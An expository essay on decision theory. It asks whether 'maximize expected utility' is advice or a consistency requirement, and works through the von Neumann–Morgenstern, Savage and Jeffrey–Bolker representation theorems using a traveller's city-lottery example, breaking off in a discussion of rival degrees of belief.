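# Utility maximization as a requirement of consistency

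## What does it mean to say that a rational person maximizes utility?

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its central rule is that a rational person maximizes expected utility, which means she prefers the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Economists use this rule in many models of choice under uncertainty, and philosophers discuss it as an account of practical rationality.

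The rule that a rational person maximizes utility can mean two things, because writers have used "utility" in two ways. Many nineteenth-century economists meant pleasure or satisfaction, which a person can have more or less of. On that meaning, the rule gives everyone the same goal. Most decision theorists now mean a number that represents how high an option ranks in a person's own preferences. The rule then sets no goal, and a person satisfies it whenever her preferences fit together well enough for such numbers to exist.

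### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference is a comparative attitude. To prefer tea to coffee is to consider tea more desirable, or more worth choosing, and to be indifferent is to consider them equally so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgment of this kind, which explains what a person chooses. Many economists have instead identified preference with choice itself, a view called revealed preference theory. On that view, someone who has to choose between two options cannot lack a ranking of them, because she always ends up doing something, whereas if preference is a judgment, she may have formed no view of how they compare.

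Daniel Hausman (2023) objects to the choice view in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. He points out that people's choices depend on their beliefs, which can be false. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, when he could in fact have eloped with her. Anyone who infers his preferences from his choice alone has to conclude that he preferred death to eloping. A defender of the choice view can reply that economists use "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking a person's choices exhibit. But economists also explain behaviour by combining preferences with beliefs, as Hausman points out, and a preference that is only a choice cannot serve in that explanation. His objection looks sound, so "preference" will mean a judgment from here on.

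In the encyclopedia's example of utility, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. *Ordinal* utilities are any numbers that put the cities in the right order. For Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, 1, 2 and 3 will do, and so will 1, 2 and 300, because only the order carries information. Suppose a travel agent offers her a coin toss that sends her to Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails. Decision theory calls this a lottery, meaning any option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. With 1, 2 and 3, the toss has an average utility of 2, the same as Bangkok. With 1, 2 and 300, it averages 150.5, far above Bangkok's 2. Both sets of numbers represent her ranking of the cities equally well, so ordinal utilities can't determine how the toss compares with Bangkok.

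To get numbers worth averaging, one has to ask her about lotteries directly. How high must the chance of Cardiff be, with Amsterdam as the alternative, before she finds the lottery exactly as attractive as Bangkok? Say the answer is 3/4. Fix the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

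EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Her lottery therefore has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and Bangkok also gets 3/4 because she is indifferent between it and the lottery. These utilities are *cardinal*, which means that the relative sizes of the gaps between them are now meaningful. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would work just as well, because the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is still three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

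This procedure did not measure how much she would enjoy any of the three cities. Another traveller who gave the same answers would get the same numbers, though one of them might love Cardiff and the other might only dislike it less than the other two cities. With more options and more lotteries, a single set of numbers may not fit all of a person's preferences. It will if the preferences obey certain axioms, and mathematicians call a proof of this a representation theorem.

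### Advice or description

Now suppose somebody could measure enjoyment, and the traveller would get 0 units from Amsterdam, 50 from Bangkok and 100 from Cardiff. The agent offers her either Bangkok or a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam. She takes Bangkok. Has she maximized utility?

If utility is enjoyment, she has not maximized it, since the lottery offers 60 units on average and Bangkok offers 50. "Maximize utility" is then advice, and she has gone against it, whatever her other preferences may be. This is the substantive reading of the rule. The quantity to be maximized could also be welfare or the strength of a person's desires. The reading is substantive because it demands more than preferences that fit together, usually because there is something for her to promote that does not depend on what she prefers. A weaker version names no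 quantity but still requires a rational person to trade good outcomes against bad ones in one particular way, even if some other way would be just as consistent.

If utility is the number built from her preferences, she has maximized it, since Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 and the lottery, a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, has a utility of 0.6. On this consistency reading, "she maximizes utility" describes the order among her preferences and gives her no guidance beyond those preferences. She can still go wrong, but only if her preferences conflict. Suppose she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff but also prefers the 60 per cent chance to Bangkok. No utilities can represent both attitudes, because Bangkok's would have to equal 0.75 and also be below 0.6. She could remove the conflict by revising either attitude, and the rule does not determine which.

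In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak finds the same ambiguity in the wording of the rule. It can mean "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation", or it can mean "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". Only the second reading is equivalent to obeying the axioms. The first can be used to criticize a person only if she has a utility function that she is failing to maximize, so her utilities must be more than a summary of preferences that already satisfy the axioms.

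The underlying disagreement is about whether preferences *reveal* a person's utilities or *define* them. If they reveal them, the traveller's answers about lotteries are like thermometer readings, evidence of a quantity that already existed. If they define them, there was nothing to measure before she had preferences. Buchak reports that the defining view is now more popular, though not universally accepted. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, sees no consensus on whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the mind.

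John Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that the double meaning of "utility" causes mistakes. When economists combine people's utilities into a measure of social welfare, they use the word for how well each person's life goes, but in the theory of choice they define it as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. Confusing the two makes it easy to infer from "people maximize utility" that people pursue their own wellbeing. A father who gives up his sleep, savings and career for a sick child may have orderly preferences, and so maximize utility in the second sense, while ruining his own life.

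### How preference took the place of pleasure

The substantive reading came first. In letters to Pierre Fermat in 1654, Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at the average of its money prizes. This rule gives an implausible result for a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, and a person who followed Pascal's rule would pay any sum for a ticket. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that wealth brings instead. He assumed that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, and so more slowly than wealth itself, which makes the ticket worth only $2 to someone who owns nothing else. Bernoulli assigned everyone the same utility function, as Buchak notes, so his rule still prescribed what people should value and by how much.

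Later in the century Jeremy Bentham used "utility" for the tendency of a thing to produce pleasure or happiness, and made it the standard for judging actions. According to Hausman, some of the utilitarians who followed this line of thought treated utility as a sensation with a certain intensity and duration. British economists of the 1870s and 1880s, such as William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth, explained what people buy in similar terms. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands 2007) illustrates their view with one bundle of goods that gives a buyer 20 units of pleasure and another that gives 25.

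By the early twentieth century few scientists still accepted introspection as a form of observation, and a theory of buying based on inner feelings looked hard to defend. Eugen Slutsky argued in 1915 that economics should not depend on psychological assumptions at all. Vilfredo Pareto, and after him John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen in 1934, replaced quantities of pleasure with a scale of preferences. This did not weaken the theory of consumer demand because, as Hands explains, any two utility functions that put the bundles in the same order predict the same purchases. But it created a serious problem for the theory of gambles. Expected utility is an average, and if utilities are merely ordinal, they give only the order of preferences, so averaging them, and therefore the instruction to maximize expected utility, is meaningless.

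The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown in 1926 that a person's preferences among gambles can determine both how strongly she believes things and how much she values them. He wanted to measure belief. As Buchak stresses, he assumed that preferences are orderly and used that order to discover what people think and want. Three years later he moved closer to the consistency reading. In a short postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped explaining subjective probability psychologically and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility.

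John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought a simpler version of the method into economics in 1944. They stated axioms for preferences among lotteries with known probabilities and proved that anyone who obeys them ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. An observer could work out a person's utilities from her preferences between pairs of options, so she no longer needed to find them by introspection.

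Not all economists welcomed this. In 1938, Paul Samuelson had begun to rebuild consumer theory on consistency among choices. If a buyer picks one option when another is available, she should never pick only the other when both are available. Hands describes the project as thoroughly behaviourist, meant to remove the last traces of mental states from economics. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, examines Samuelson's writings from 1936 to 1940 and rejects the label. Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected utility, but he had come to accept it by 1952, partly because of the statistician Leonard Savage. Moscati (2016) traces this change in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*.

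Savage's 1954 theorem does not take probabilities as given. In his example, a cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and must decide, without knowing the odds, whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. If her preferences among such acts obey Savage's axioms, they determine both a utility for each outcome and a probability for each event, and she ranks the acts by expected utility. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* treats Savage's book as the culmination of the history that gave mainstream economists their present picture of the rational agent. In that picture, a person's utilities and probabilities both come from her own preferences, and rationality requires only that those preferences obey the axioms.

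### Coherence and reasons

Buchak compares the axioms to logic. A person's beliefs can be unreasonable given her evidence, or they can contradict one another. Preferences, on this comparison, can also be unreasonable or inconsistent, and the axioms are supposed to spell out consistency. Philosophers call having attitudes that cohere with one another *structural rationality*. *Substantive rationality* is responding correctly to one's reasons, the considerations that count for or against believing or doing something.

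The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. She is structurally irrational because her beliefs are inconsistent, whether or not the eggs are overcooked. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse is irrational in a different way. He has strong reasons not to do it, but his beliefs and intentions may be coherent. Similarly, Derek Parfit describes a person who is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. This person's preferences may be consistent, but most people would still call them irrational.

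Judgments about structure usually concern a combination of attitudes, and one can make them without deciding which attitude is at fault. They also require no knowledge of the person's circumstances and little attention to what her attitudes are about. For example, one can see that something has gone wrong in the traveller's clash over Bangkok without knowing what Bangkok is like in July or whether she would be happier in Cardiff.

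"Substantive" has slightly different meanings in the two pairs of terms. Someone who takes utility to be strength of desire holds a substantive reading of the rule, since desires exist before the theorist represents preferences. But the demand that preferences match beliefs and desires is a demand for coherence among attitudes. Stephen Darwall, whose 1983 book did much to start the modern debate, classed the principle of maximizing subjective utility as structural for this sort of reason.

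Darwall also saw why coherence and reasons should be kept apart. In a case adapted from his book, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Her attitudes are incoherent, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has a reason to pick up the cleaver. Darwall answers that coherence is a requirement in its own right and implies nothing about what anyone has reason to do. Jo could satisfy it just as well by giving up her intention to kill Jay.

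A requirement has *normative force* if there is a real reason to comply with it, and many requirements have none. An old duelling code requires a gentleman to answer an insult with a challenge, but he may have no reason to do so. Because Darwall separates coherence from reasons, one may ask whether the requirement to be coherent has any more normative force than the code.

The consistency reading of expected utility is appealing largely because it assumes so little, since it sets no goal and needs no theory of the good life. Yet decision theorists who accept it usually also say that people *ought* to obey the axioms, and that someone who breaks them has made a mistake. This raises the question of whether consistency alone can give people a reason to obey. If her only mistake is that no expected utility formula fits her preferences, it is unclear why she should care. If she has some further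 reason to care, it may turn out to be an aim of the kind that the consistency reading was meant to avoid.

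## How is a utility function built from preferences?

The traveller's utility for Bangkok came from a single question about a lottery. Similar questions can supply a utility for every outcome, and these numbers will fit all her preferences among lotteries if those preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The proof needs no advanced mathematics when there are finitely many outcomes.

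### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be lotteries. L ≻ M means a person prefers L to M, L ~ M means she is indifferent between them, and L ≽ M means she considers L at least as good as M. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives her L with probability p and N otherwise. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The axioms apply to all lotteries over the outcomes, including mixtures of mixtures.

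- *Completeness*: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. She can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity*: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
- *Independence*: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p strictly between 0 and 1.

Peter Fishburn's *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of the theories published up to 1980, gives Continuity and Independence in this form. Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely good or infinitely bad. The traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, so she must prefer a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a certain trip to Bangkok if the chance of Amsterdam is small enough. The same would hold if the worst outcome were death, although the chance might then have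 to be extremely small.

Suppose the traveller chooses between L and M before a coin is tossed. If the coin lands heads, she gets N regardless of her choice. If it lands tails, she gets the option she chose. If she prefers L to M, Independence requires her to choose L, whatever she thinks of N. Many people violate this axiom in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake.

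The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

EU is the expected utility formula, with u supplying the utilities.

### The proof

The person can rank the outcomes from worst to best, perhaps with ties, because her preferences satisfy Completeness and Transitivity. Call a worst outcome w and a best outcome b. If she is indifferent between w and b, she is indifferent among all lotteries, and giving every outcome the same number represents her preferences. Otherwise, let u(w) = 0 and u(b) = 1.

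If two lotteries have only b and w as prizes, she must prefer the one with the higher chance of b. Suppose 60 of 100 tickets pay b in the first lottery, 50 of 100 pay b in the second, and the rest pay w. We can match the tickets so that 50 pay b in both lotteries and 40 pay w in both. The lotteries then differ only on the other 10 tickets, which pay b in the first and w in the second. Since she prefers b to w, Independence requires her to prefer the first lottery.

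Next, take any outcome x that is better than w and worse than b. Exactly one chance of b, with w as the alternative, makes a lottery as good as x. As the chance of b rises from 0 to 1, the lottery goes from worse than x to better than x, and because it improves all the way, there is a single point at which it stops being worse. The lottery at that point can't be better than x. If it were, then by Continuity she could mix in a little more of w and still have something better than x. But that mixture would have a lower chance of b, and every lottery with a lower chance is worse than x. A similar argument shows that the lottery at that point can't be worse than x, so by Completeness she is indifferent between the two. Let u(x) be the chance of b at that point. For the traveller, u(Bangkok) is 3/4.

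The next step is to replace each outcome in a lottery with the b-or-w lottery that is equally good. This requires a version of Independence for indifference: if L ~ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ pM + (1 − p)N. The axiom as stated covers only strict preference, but the version for indifference follows from it and Continuity. Suppose she is indifferent between L and M but prefers the mixture containing L to the one containing M. By Continuity, we can improve M slightly, by adding a tiny chance of something better, without reversing her preference between the mixtures. But she prefers the improved M to L, so by Independence she must also prefer the mixture containing it, which is a contradiction. (If nothing is better than M, we can make L slightly worse instead.) Fishburn also gives an equivalent set of axioms, by Israel Herstein and John Milnor, that starts from indifference, but remarks that the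 equivalence is far from obvious.

Suppose a lottery offers a 20 per cent chance of Cardiff, a 50 per cent chance of Bangkok and a 30 per cent chance of Amsterdam. If Bangkok is replaced with its equivalent, a traveller who draws it faces a second draw, with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The laws of probability reduce the two draws to one, in which the chance of Cardiff is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.575 and the chance of Amsterdam is 0.425. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this reduction as a further technical assumption of the theorem. It assumes that the traveller cares about the final probabilities and not about the number of draws.

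The same procedure works for any lottery. If it yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then substitution and reduction turn it into an equally good lottery between b and w, in which the chance of b is

p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ).

This is the lottery's expected utility. She can therefore compare any two lotteries by reducing both to chances of the best outcome, b, and she must prefer the one with the higher chance. So she ranks lotteries by expected utility. The average follows from the axioms as the total probability of b, so she never had to assume that averaging was the right way to evaluate a risk.

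Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, points out that the theorem is an if-and-only-if claim, so the converse also needs a proof. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u. Her preferences are complete and transitive because the order of real numbers is. They satisfy Independence because the expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N is p × EU(L) + (1 − p) × EU(N), so the N terms cancel when she compares it with pM + (1 − p)N. They satisfy Continuity because adding a small enough chance of N changes the expected utility by an arbitrarily small amount.

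Anyone who maximizes the expectation of a utility function satisfies all the axioms, so a person who violates even one of them cannot be described as maximizing expected utility. If the axioms are rules of consistency, as the consistency reading supposes, then the instruction to maximize expected utility is equivalent to an instruction to have consistent preferences among lotteries.

### What one answer commits her to

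Write A for Amsterdam, B for Bangkok and C for Cardiff. The travel agent now offers the traveller two tickets that she has never thought about. One gives her an even chance of B or A. The other gives her a 0.4 chance of C, otherwise A. Their expected utilities are

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375 for the even chance of B or A,

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 for the 0.4 chance of C.

So she must prefer the 0.4 chance of Cardiff. This may look as though the formula is now telling her what to want, but one can derive the same preference without mentioning utilities:

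1. She is indifferent between B and a 3/4 chance of C, otherwise A.
2. By Independence, an even chance of B or A is as good as an even chance of *that lottery* or A.
3. An even chance of a 3/4 chance is a 0.375 chance, so this is the same as a 0.375 chance of C, otherwise A.
4. She prefers C to A, so she prefers a 0.4 chance of C to a 0.375 chance. (With 1,000 tickets, the two lotteries differ on just 25, which pay C in one and A in the other.)
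5. By Transitivity, she prefers the 0.4 chance of C to the even chance of B or A.

Apart from the arithmetic in the third step, each step uses either a preference she already had or an axiom, and the utilities only record the result.

If she considers the tickets carefully and still prefers the even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, her preferences conflict, and she can repair them in several ways. She could change her mind about the tickets. She could decide that she had undervalued Bangkok, and that it is really as good as some chance of Cardiff above 0.8. If that chance is 0.85, for example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is worth 0.425, and she was right to prefer it. She could even decide that she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, in which case a 0.375 chance of Cardiff is better than a 0.4 chance. Each change makes her preferences satisfy all four axioms, and the theorem gives her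 no reason to choose one over another. She can't use her utility function to choose either, because she doesn't have one until she removes the conflict.

She may well have grounds for choosing among the repairs. People find it hard to say whether a city is worth a 75 or an 85 per cent chance of another, so she might trust her reaction to the two tickets more than her original answer. But the axioms don't determine which of her attitudes is more reliable.

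The example also shows how demanding consistency is. The traveller can rank the three cities however she likes and give any answer to the question about Bangkok, but the axioms then determine her preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those cities. With n outcomes, she needs to answer at most n − 2 such questions, one for each outcome between the best and the worst.

### How much the preferences determine

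The zero point and the unit of utility are arbitrary, and one can now prove that nothing else about it is. Suppose someone uses a different function v, and v also represents the traveller's preferences by expected utility. Since she is indifferent between each outcome x and its equivalent lottery, v must give the two the same value:

v(x) = u(x) × v(b) + (1 − u(x)) × v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)] × u(x) + v(w).

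The term in square brackets is a positive constant because b is better than w, and v(w) is a constant too. So every function that works has the form v = k × u + m, with k positive. Every function of that form also works, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to every expected utility, which leaves their order unchanged. Mathematicians therefore call the utility function *unique up to a positive linear transformation*.

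Only features that stay the same under every such transformation carry information about her. Ratios of differences between utilities stay the same, but ratios of the utilities themselves do not. Bangkok has 3/4 of Cardiff's utility if Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, but 4/5 if they have utilities of 1, 4 and 5. Sums across people also change. Suppose two travellers both have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, and a charity can send one to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok. The total is 1.75 whichever of them goes to Cardiff. But the first traveller's utilities represent her preferences just as well when multiplied by 100, and the total is then higher if she goes to Cardiff. Adding utilities across people therefore requires a decision about how their scales compare, and neither person's preferences contain that information.

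Uniqueness also depends on choosing to combine utilities and probabilities by averaging. With other formulas, other numbers can represent the same preferences, which casts doubt on whether a person really has the utilities the theorem assigns.

### Getting probabilities from preferences

The travel agent told the traveller the chances, but nobody can give them to a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit. Even if she has weather statistics, she must judge whether they apply to that day. Savage's theorem covers cases like hers.

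Savage distinguishes *states*, which are ways the world might be that the person cannot influence, from *outcomes*, which are what she cares about. An *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. For the cook who is making an omelette, adding the sixth egg yields a larger omelette in states where the egg is good and a ruined one in states where it is rotten. Savage's main axioms concern preferences among acts. In plain words they are:

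- *P1*: her preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
- *P2, the Sure Thing Principle*: if two acts have the same outcome whenever some event fails to occur, her preference between them does not depend on what that shared outcome is.
- *P3*: if she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it whichever event occurs, leaving aside events that she regards as certain not to occur.
- *P4*: if she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.
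- *P5*: she is not indifferent among all acts.
- *P6*: if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any one of them, to anything at all, would not reverse her preference.

P2 corresponds to Independence. Consider four acts that depend on tomorrow's weather:

| Act | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
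| f | a book | £10 |
| g | a record | £10 |
| f′ | a book | nothing |
| g′ | a record | nothing |

If she prefers f to g, P2 requires her to prefer f′ to g′. In each comparison, both acts give the same outcome in dry weather, so only the difference between the book and the record should matter.

Savage uses bets to define when a person considers one event more likely than another. Suppose she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if her train is late. Then, by definition, she considers rain more likely. The definition needs P4 because it would give conflicting answers if her choice changed with the prize. The first five axioms ensure that "more likely than" behaves as a probability ranking should. For example, if rain is more likely than a late train, then "rain or an earthquake" is more likely than "a late train or an earthquake", as long as the earthquake can't coincide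 with either.

P6 makes it possible to turn the ranking into numbers by guaranteeing events fine enough to measure with. Suppose the states include the results of ten coin tosses, and she is indifferent about which of the 1,024 possible sequences to bet on. She would rather bet on rain than on a list of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 308 than on rain. Her probability for rain then lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses would narrow this range, and in the limit only one number fits.

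Once every event has a probability, each act with finitely many possible outcomes amounts to a lottery. Savage showed that the agent's preferences among these lotteries obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so their theorem supplies the utilities. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to a positive linear transformation. Acts with infinitely many outcomes require a seventh axiom. Fishburn later proved that this axiom keeps all utilities within finite limits, which Savage did not know when he wrote his book.

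Ramsey had proceeded in the opposite order, as Fishburn explains. He began with an event on which the person is equally happy to bet either way, which therefore has probability 1/2, and used gambles on it to measure utilities. He then used the utilities to measure other probabilities. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as "Cardiff if it rains, otherwise Amsterdam", her probability for rain is

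(u(Bangkok) − u(Amsterdam)) / (u(Cardiff) − u(Amsterdam)) = 0.75.

Ramsey only sketched his theorem. Savage gave a full proof, but it relies on strong assumptions about which acts a person can compare. Every way of assigning outcomes to states has to count as an act, including *constant acts*, which have the same outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the difficulty with the outcome "total bliss for everyone". Savage needs an act that produces this outcome in every state, even those in which a meteor has wiped out the human race.

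P3 makes this worse. Someone who likes lemonade more on hot days than on cold ones violates P3 if "I drink lemonade" is an outcome, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then there must be an act that yields this outcome even when the weather is cold. Savage thought it reasonable to ask for preferences about such acts. Fishburn still rates Savage's theory among the best because most of its axioms are simple and appealing.

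The more serious problem for the consistency reading is that some of Savage's axioms don't look like rules of consistency. A person who is indifferent among all acts violates P5, but her attitudes don't conflict. A cook who distinguishes only two states, a good egg and a rotten one, each with probability above 0, violates P6 because she can't divide them into smaller events. She may still choose by expected utility without any mistake. Everyone who maximizes expected utility obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but the cook shows that she needn't obey Savage's six. Fishburn finds the same difficulty in nearly every theory he reviews, because axioms simple enough to be convincing give a representation only with strong assumptions about the available options. *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* similarly holds that it would be very unusual for postulates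 to guarantee satisfactory measures of both probability and utility and also all be plainly rational.

A defender of Savage can treat P5 and P6 as conditions under which measurement is possible, and only the other axioms as requirements of rationality. P5 and P6 then describe the people to whom the theorem applies. This seems right, but it weakens the result, because someone who violates P6 may be consistent, and the theorem does not show that she has a unique set of probabilities or any utilities.

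### One set of objects for belief and desire

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without constant acts in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. In their theory, preferences concern *propositions*, such as "it will rain" or "I will stop smoking". Each proposition has a probability and a utility. Jeffrey thought of the utility as the proposition's value as news, or how glad the person would be to learn that it was true. An act is a proposition that the person can make true.

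A proposition can usually be true in several ways. Its utility is the average of the utilities of those ways, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

U(X) = P(X₁ given X) × U(X₁) + … + P(Xₙ given X) × U(Xₙ).

Suppose a smoker believes her probability of a long life is 0.6 if she continues and 0.8 if she stops. Smoking has a utility of 10 with a long life and 4 with a short one, and not smoking has utilities of 9 and 3. The expected utility of continuing is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and the expected utility of stopping is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, so she prefers to stop.

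If she used Savage's theory and treated "long life" and "short life" as the states, she would have to continue smoking, because smoking is better by one unit in each state. Savage's theory therefore requires states that her choice does not affect, such as how her body would respond to smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is awkward for a theory that derives beliefs from preferences. To set up the problem properly, one must already know which events she thinks her acts affect.

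Bolker's axioms require preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to meet two further conditions. One of these, *averaging*, applies to propositions X and Y that can't both be true. If a person prefers X to Y, "X or Y" must rank strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between X and Y, "X or Y" must be just as good as each. For example, if she would rather win a car than a bicycle, the news that she has won one or the other should be worse than the news that she has won the car and better than the news that she has won the bicycle.

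The *impartiality* axiom is used to compare probabilities. Suppose an agent considers X and Y equally good, and Z better than both and incompatible with both. If she is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", she must consider X and Y equally likely, since otherwise one of the combinations would give a better chance of Z. The axiom requires her to remain indifferent when any other proposition incompatible with X and Y replaces Z. Jeffrey acknowledged that "The axiom is there because we need it".

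Fishburn has a different worry, about how the theory treats acts. If a woman prefers tea to coffee and can have whichever she likes, "I will have tea or coffee" should be as good as "I will have tea", because she will choose tea. But Averaging implies that it is worse. The contradiction can be avoided only if her choosing coffee has some probability, and it is odd for her to treat her own decision as a matter of chance while she is making it.

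Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem also determines less than Savage's. Suppose a person's preferences are represented by the first pair of rows below, and no proposition has a utility of −4 or less. The second pair then represents exactly the same preferences:

| | Rain | No rain | Rain or no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| First utility | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second probability | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
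| Second utility | −7 | 3 | 0 |

The second pair comes from multiplying the probability P of every proposition by 1 + U/4, where U is its utility, and replacing the utility with 1.75 × U / (1 + U/4). The new utilities are in the same order as the old, and they still obey Jeffrey's averaging formula. For instance, 0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 3 = 0, just as 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0. This change is a *fractional linear transformation*, and Bolker proved that his axioms allow all changes of this type that keep the probabilities positive and the utilities in order.

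The two pairs disagree about whether rain is more likely than not and about the size of the gaps between utilities. In the first pair, learning that it will stay dry raises utility, compared with no news, by more than learning that it will rain lowers it. In the second, it raises utility by less. This can't happen in Savage's theory, which, unlike Jeffrey's, lets a person stake the same prize on different events and guarantees, through P3, that the prize is worth the same to her in each.

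If utilities had no upper or lower limit, the probabilities would be unique, and the utilities would be unique up to a positive linear transformation. James Joyce proposes another remedy. He accepts that preferences alone should not determine a person's beliefs, and he adds "more likely than" as a separate attitude with its own axioms. This makes the probabilities unique and restores the usual uniqueness of utilities. But the utilities then depend on her judgments of likelihood as well as her preferences, so her preferences alone no longer define them.

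## Does being representable as a maximizer mean that one maximizes anything?

The representation theorems seem to support a short argument. A rational person's preferences obey the axioms. If they do, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks her options exactly as she does. So a rational person maximizes expected utility.

On the consistency reading this argument is valid, because its conclusion means only that such a function exists. It does not follow that she has a quantity called utility in her mind or her life and chooses so as to get the most of it on average, though people often draw this stronger conclusion. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a bank's cash machine as a human teller who never tires, even though it isn't one.

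### Another formula for the same preferences

Take the traveller's utilities, u, and give each city a new number, v = e^u, where e is about 2.718:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| v | 1 | 2.117 | 2.718 |

Ordinary averages of v do not fit her preferences. A 3/4 chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam, averages 0.75 × 2.718 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.289. That is more than Bangkok's 2.117, yet she is indifferent between the two. But suppose we use a weighted geometric mean, which means raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The lottery then gets 2.718^0.75 × 1^0.25 = 2.117, the same as Bangkok. The two tickets that the travel agent offered her get

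2.117^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 1.455 for the even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam,

2.718^0.4 × 1^0.6 = 1.492 for the 0.4 chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam.

So she must prefer the 0.4 chance of Cardiff, as before. The two formulas agree about every lottery, because

v(x₁)^p₁ × … × v(xₙ)^pₙ = e^(p₁ × u(x₁) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)) = e^EU,

and e^EU rises whenever EU does.

Her preferences can therefore be represented as maximizing either the expected value of u or the geometric mean of v. The proof that utilities are unique still holds, because it assumes that lotteries are ranked by expected value, and the geometric mean of v is not the expected value of v. But the second formula matters to anyone who thinks the numbers measure how much she cares. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as big as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on u's scale but less than twice as big on v's, and her preferences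 among lotteries fit both.

### Rival degrees of belief

The same problem arises for beliefs. Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argued that preferences which obey the axioms are also compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His example replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. If the traveller's probability for rain is 0.75, then b is 7.75 for rain and 3.25 for dry weather. These add up to 11, but "rain or dry weather" is certain, so its b is 10.

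To recover her preferences from b, we have to change the formula as well. For each event, multiply b by the utility of the outcome and then subtract that utility once. Finally, add up the results. She was indifferent between Bangkok and "Cardiff if it rains, otherwise Amsterdam", and the new formula agrees:

(7.75 × 1 − 1) + (3.25 × 0 − 0) = 6.75 for the bet on rain,

10 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 6.75 for Bangkok.

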